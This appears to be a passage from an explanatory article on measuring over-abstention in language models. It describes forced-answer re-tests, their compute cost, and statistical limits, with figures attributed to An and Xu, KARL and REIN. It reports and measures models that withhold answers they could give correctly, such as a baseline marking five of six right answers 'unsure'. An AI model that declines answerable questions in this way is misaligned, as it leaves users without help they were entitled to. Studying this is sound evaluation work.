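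With some models, part of this test takes no extra work. An and Xu's models write an answer before marking it "unsure", so an evaluator can grade the answers they withhold. When asked for the juice brand of the Coca-Cola Company, one baseline model produced the right answer in six of ten samples but marked five of the six "unsure". However, An and Xu's own method takes three to four times as long as plain answering to generate a response.

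For other models, the re-test takes a lot of compute. The Natural Questions validation set has 3,610 questions, so collecting 64 forced answers to each means generating and grading about 231,000 responses, more than the 153,600 rollouts in KARL's whole training run.

A version that needs far fewer samples takes one forced answer to each question the model declined. For KARL, this would be about 1,470 answers, enough to estimate the share it could have answered correctly to within about 2.6 percentage points. But if 30 per cent were correct, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model knew 30 per cent of the answers and none of the rest, or had a 0.3 chance on every question. With a threshold of one half, the model over-abstained on 30 per cent of these questions in the first case and on none in the second.

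Even 64 samples leave some errors near the threshold. For example, a question with p = 0.45 would still score one half or more about a quarter of the time. The earlier cautions about forced answers and graders also apply, although unclear outputs made little difference for REIN in ordinary testing. Huang and colleagues found that 53 of its 3,220 outputs contradicted themselves, and that interpreting these in the model's favour raised coverage only from 90.4 to 91.0 per cent.

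The re-test also measures each model against its own boundary, so a model that had forgotten everything and declined every question would show no over-abstention and no wrong answers. Evaluators therefore still need to report the share of correct answers. Running the same forced test on the starting model would show which answers the trained model had gained and lost, but would roughly double the amount of testing.
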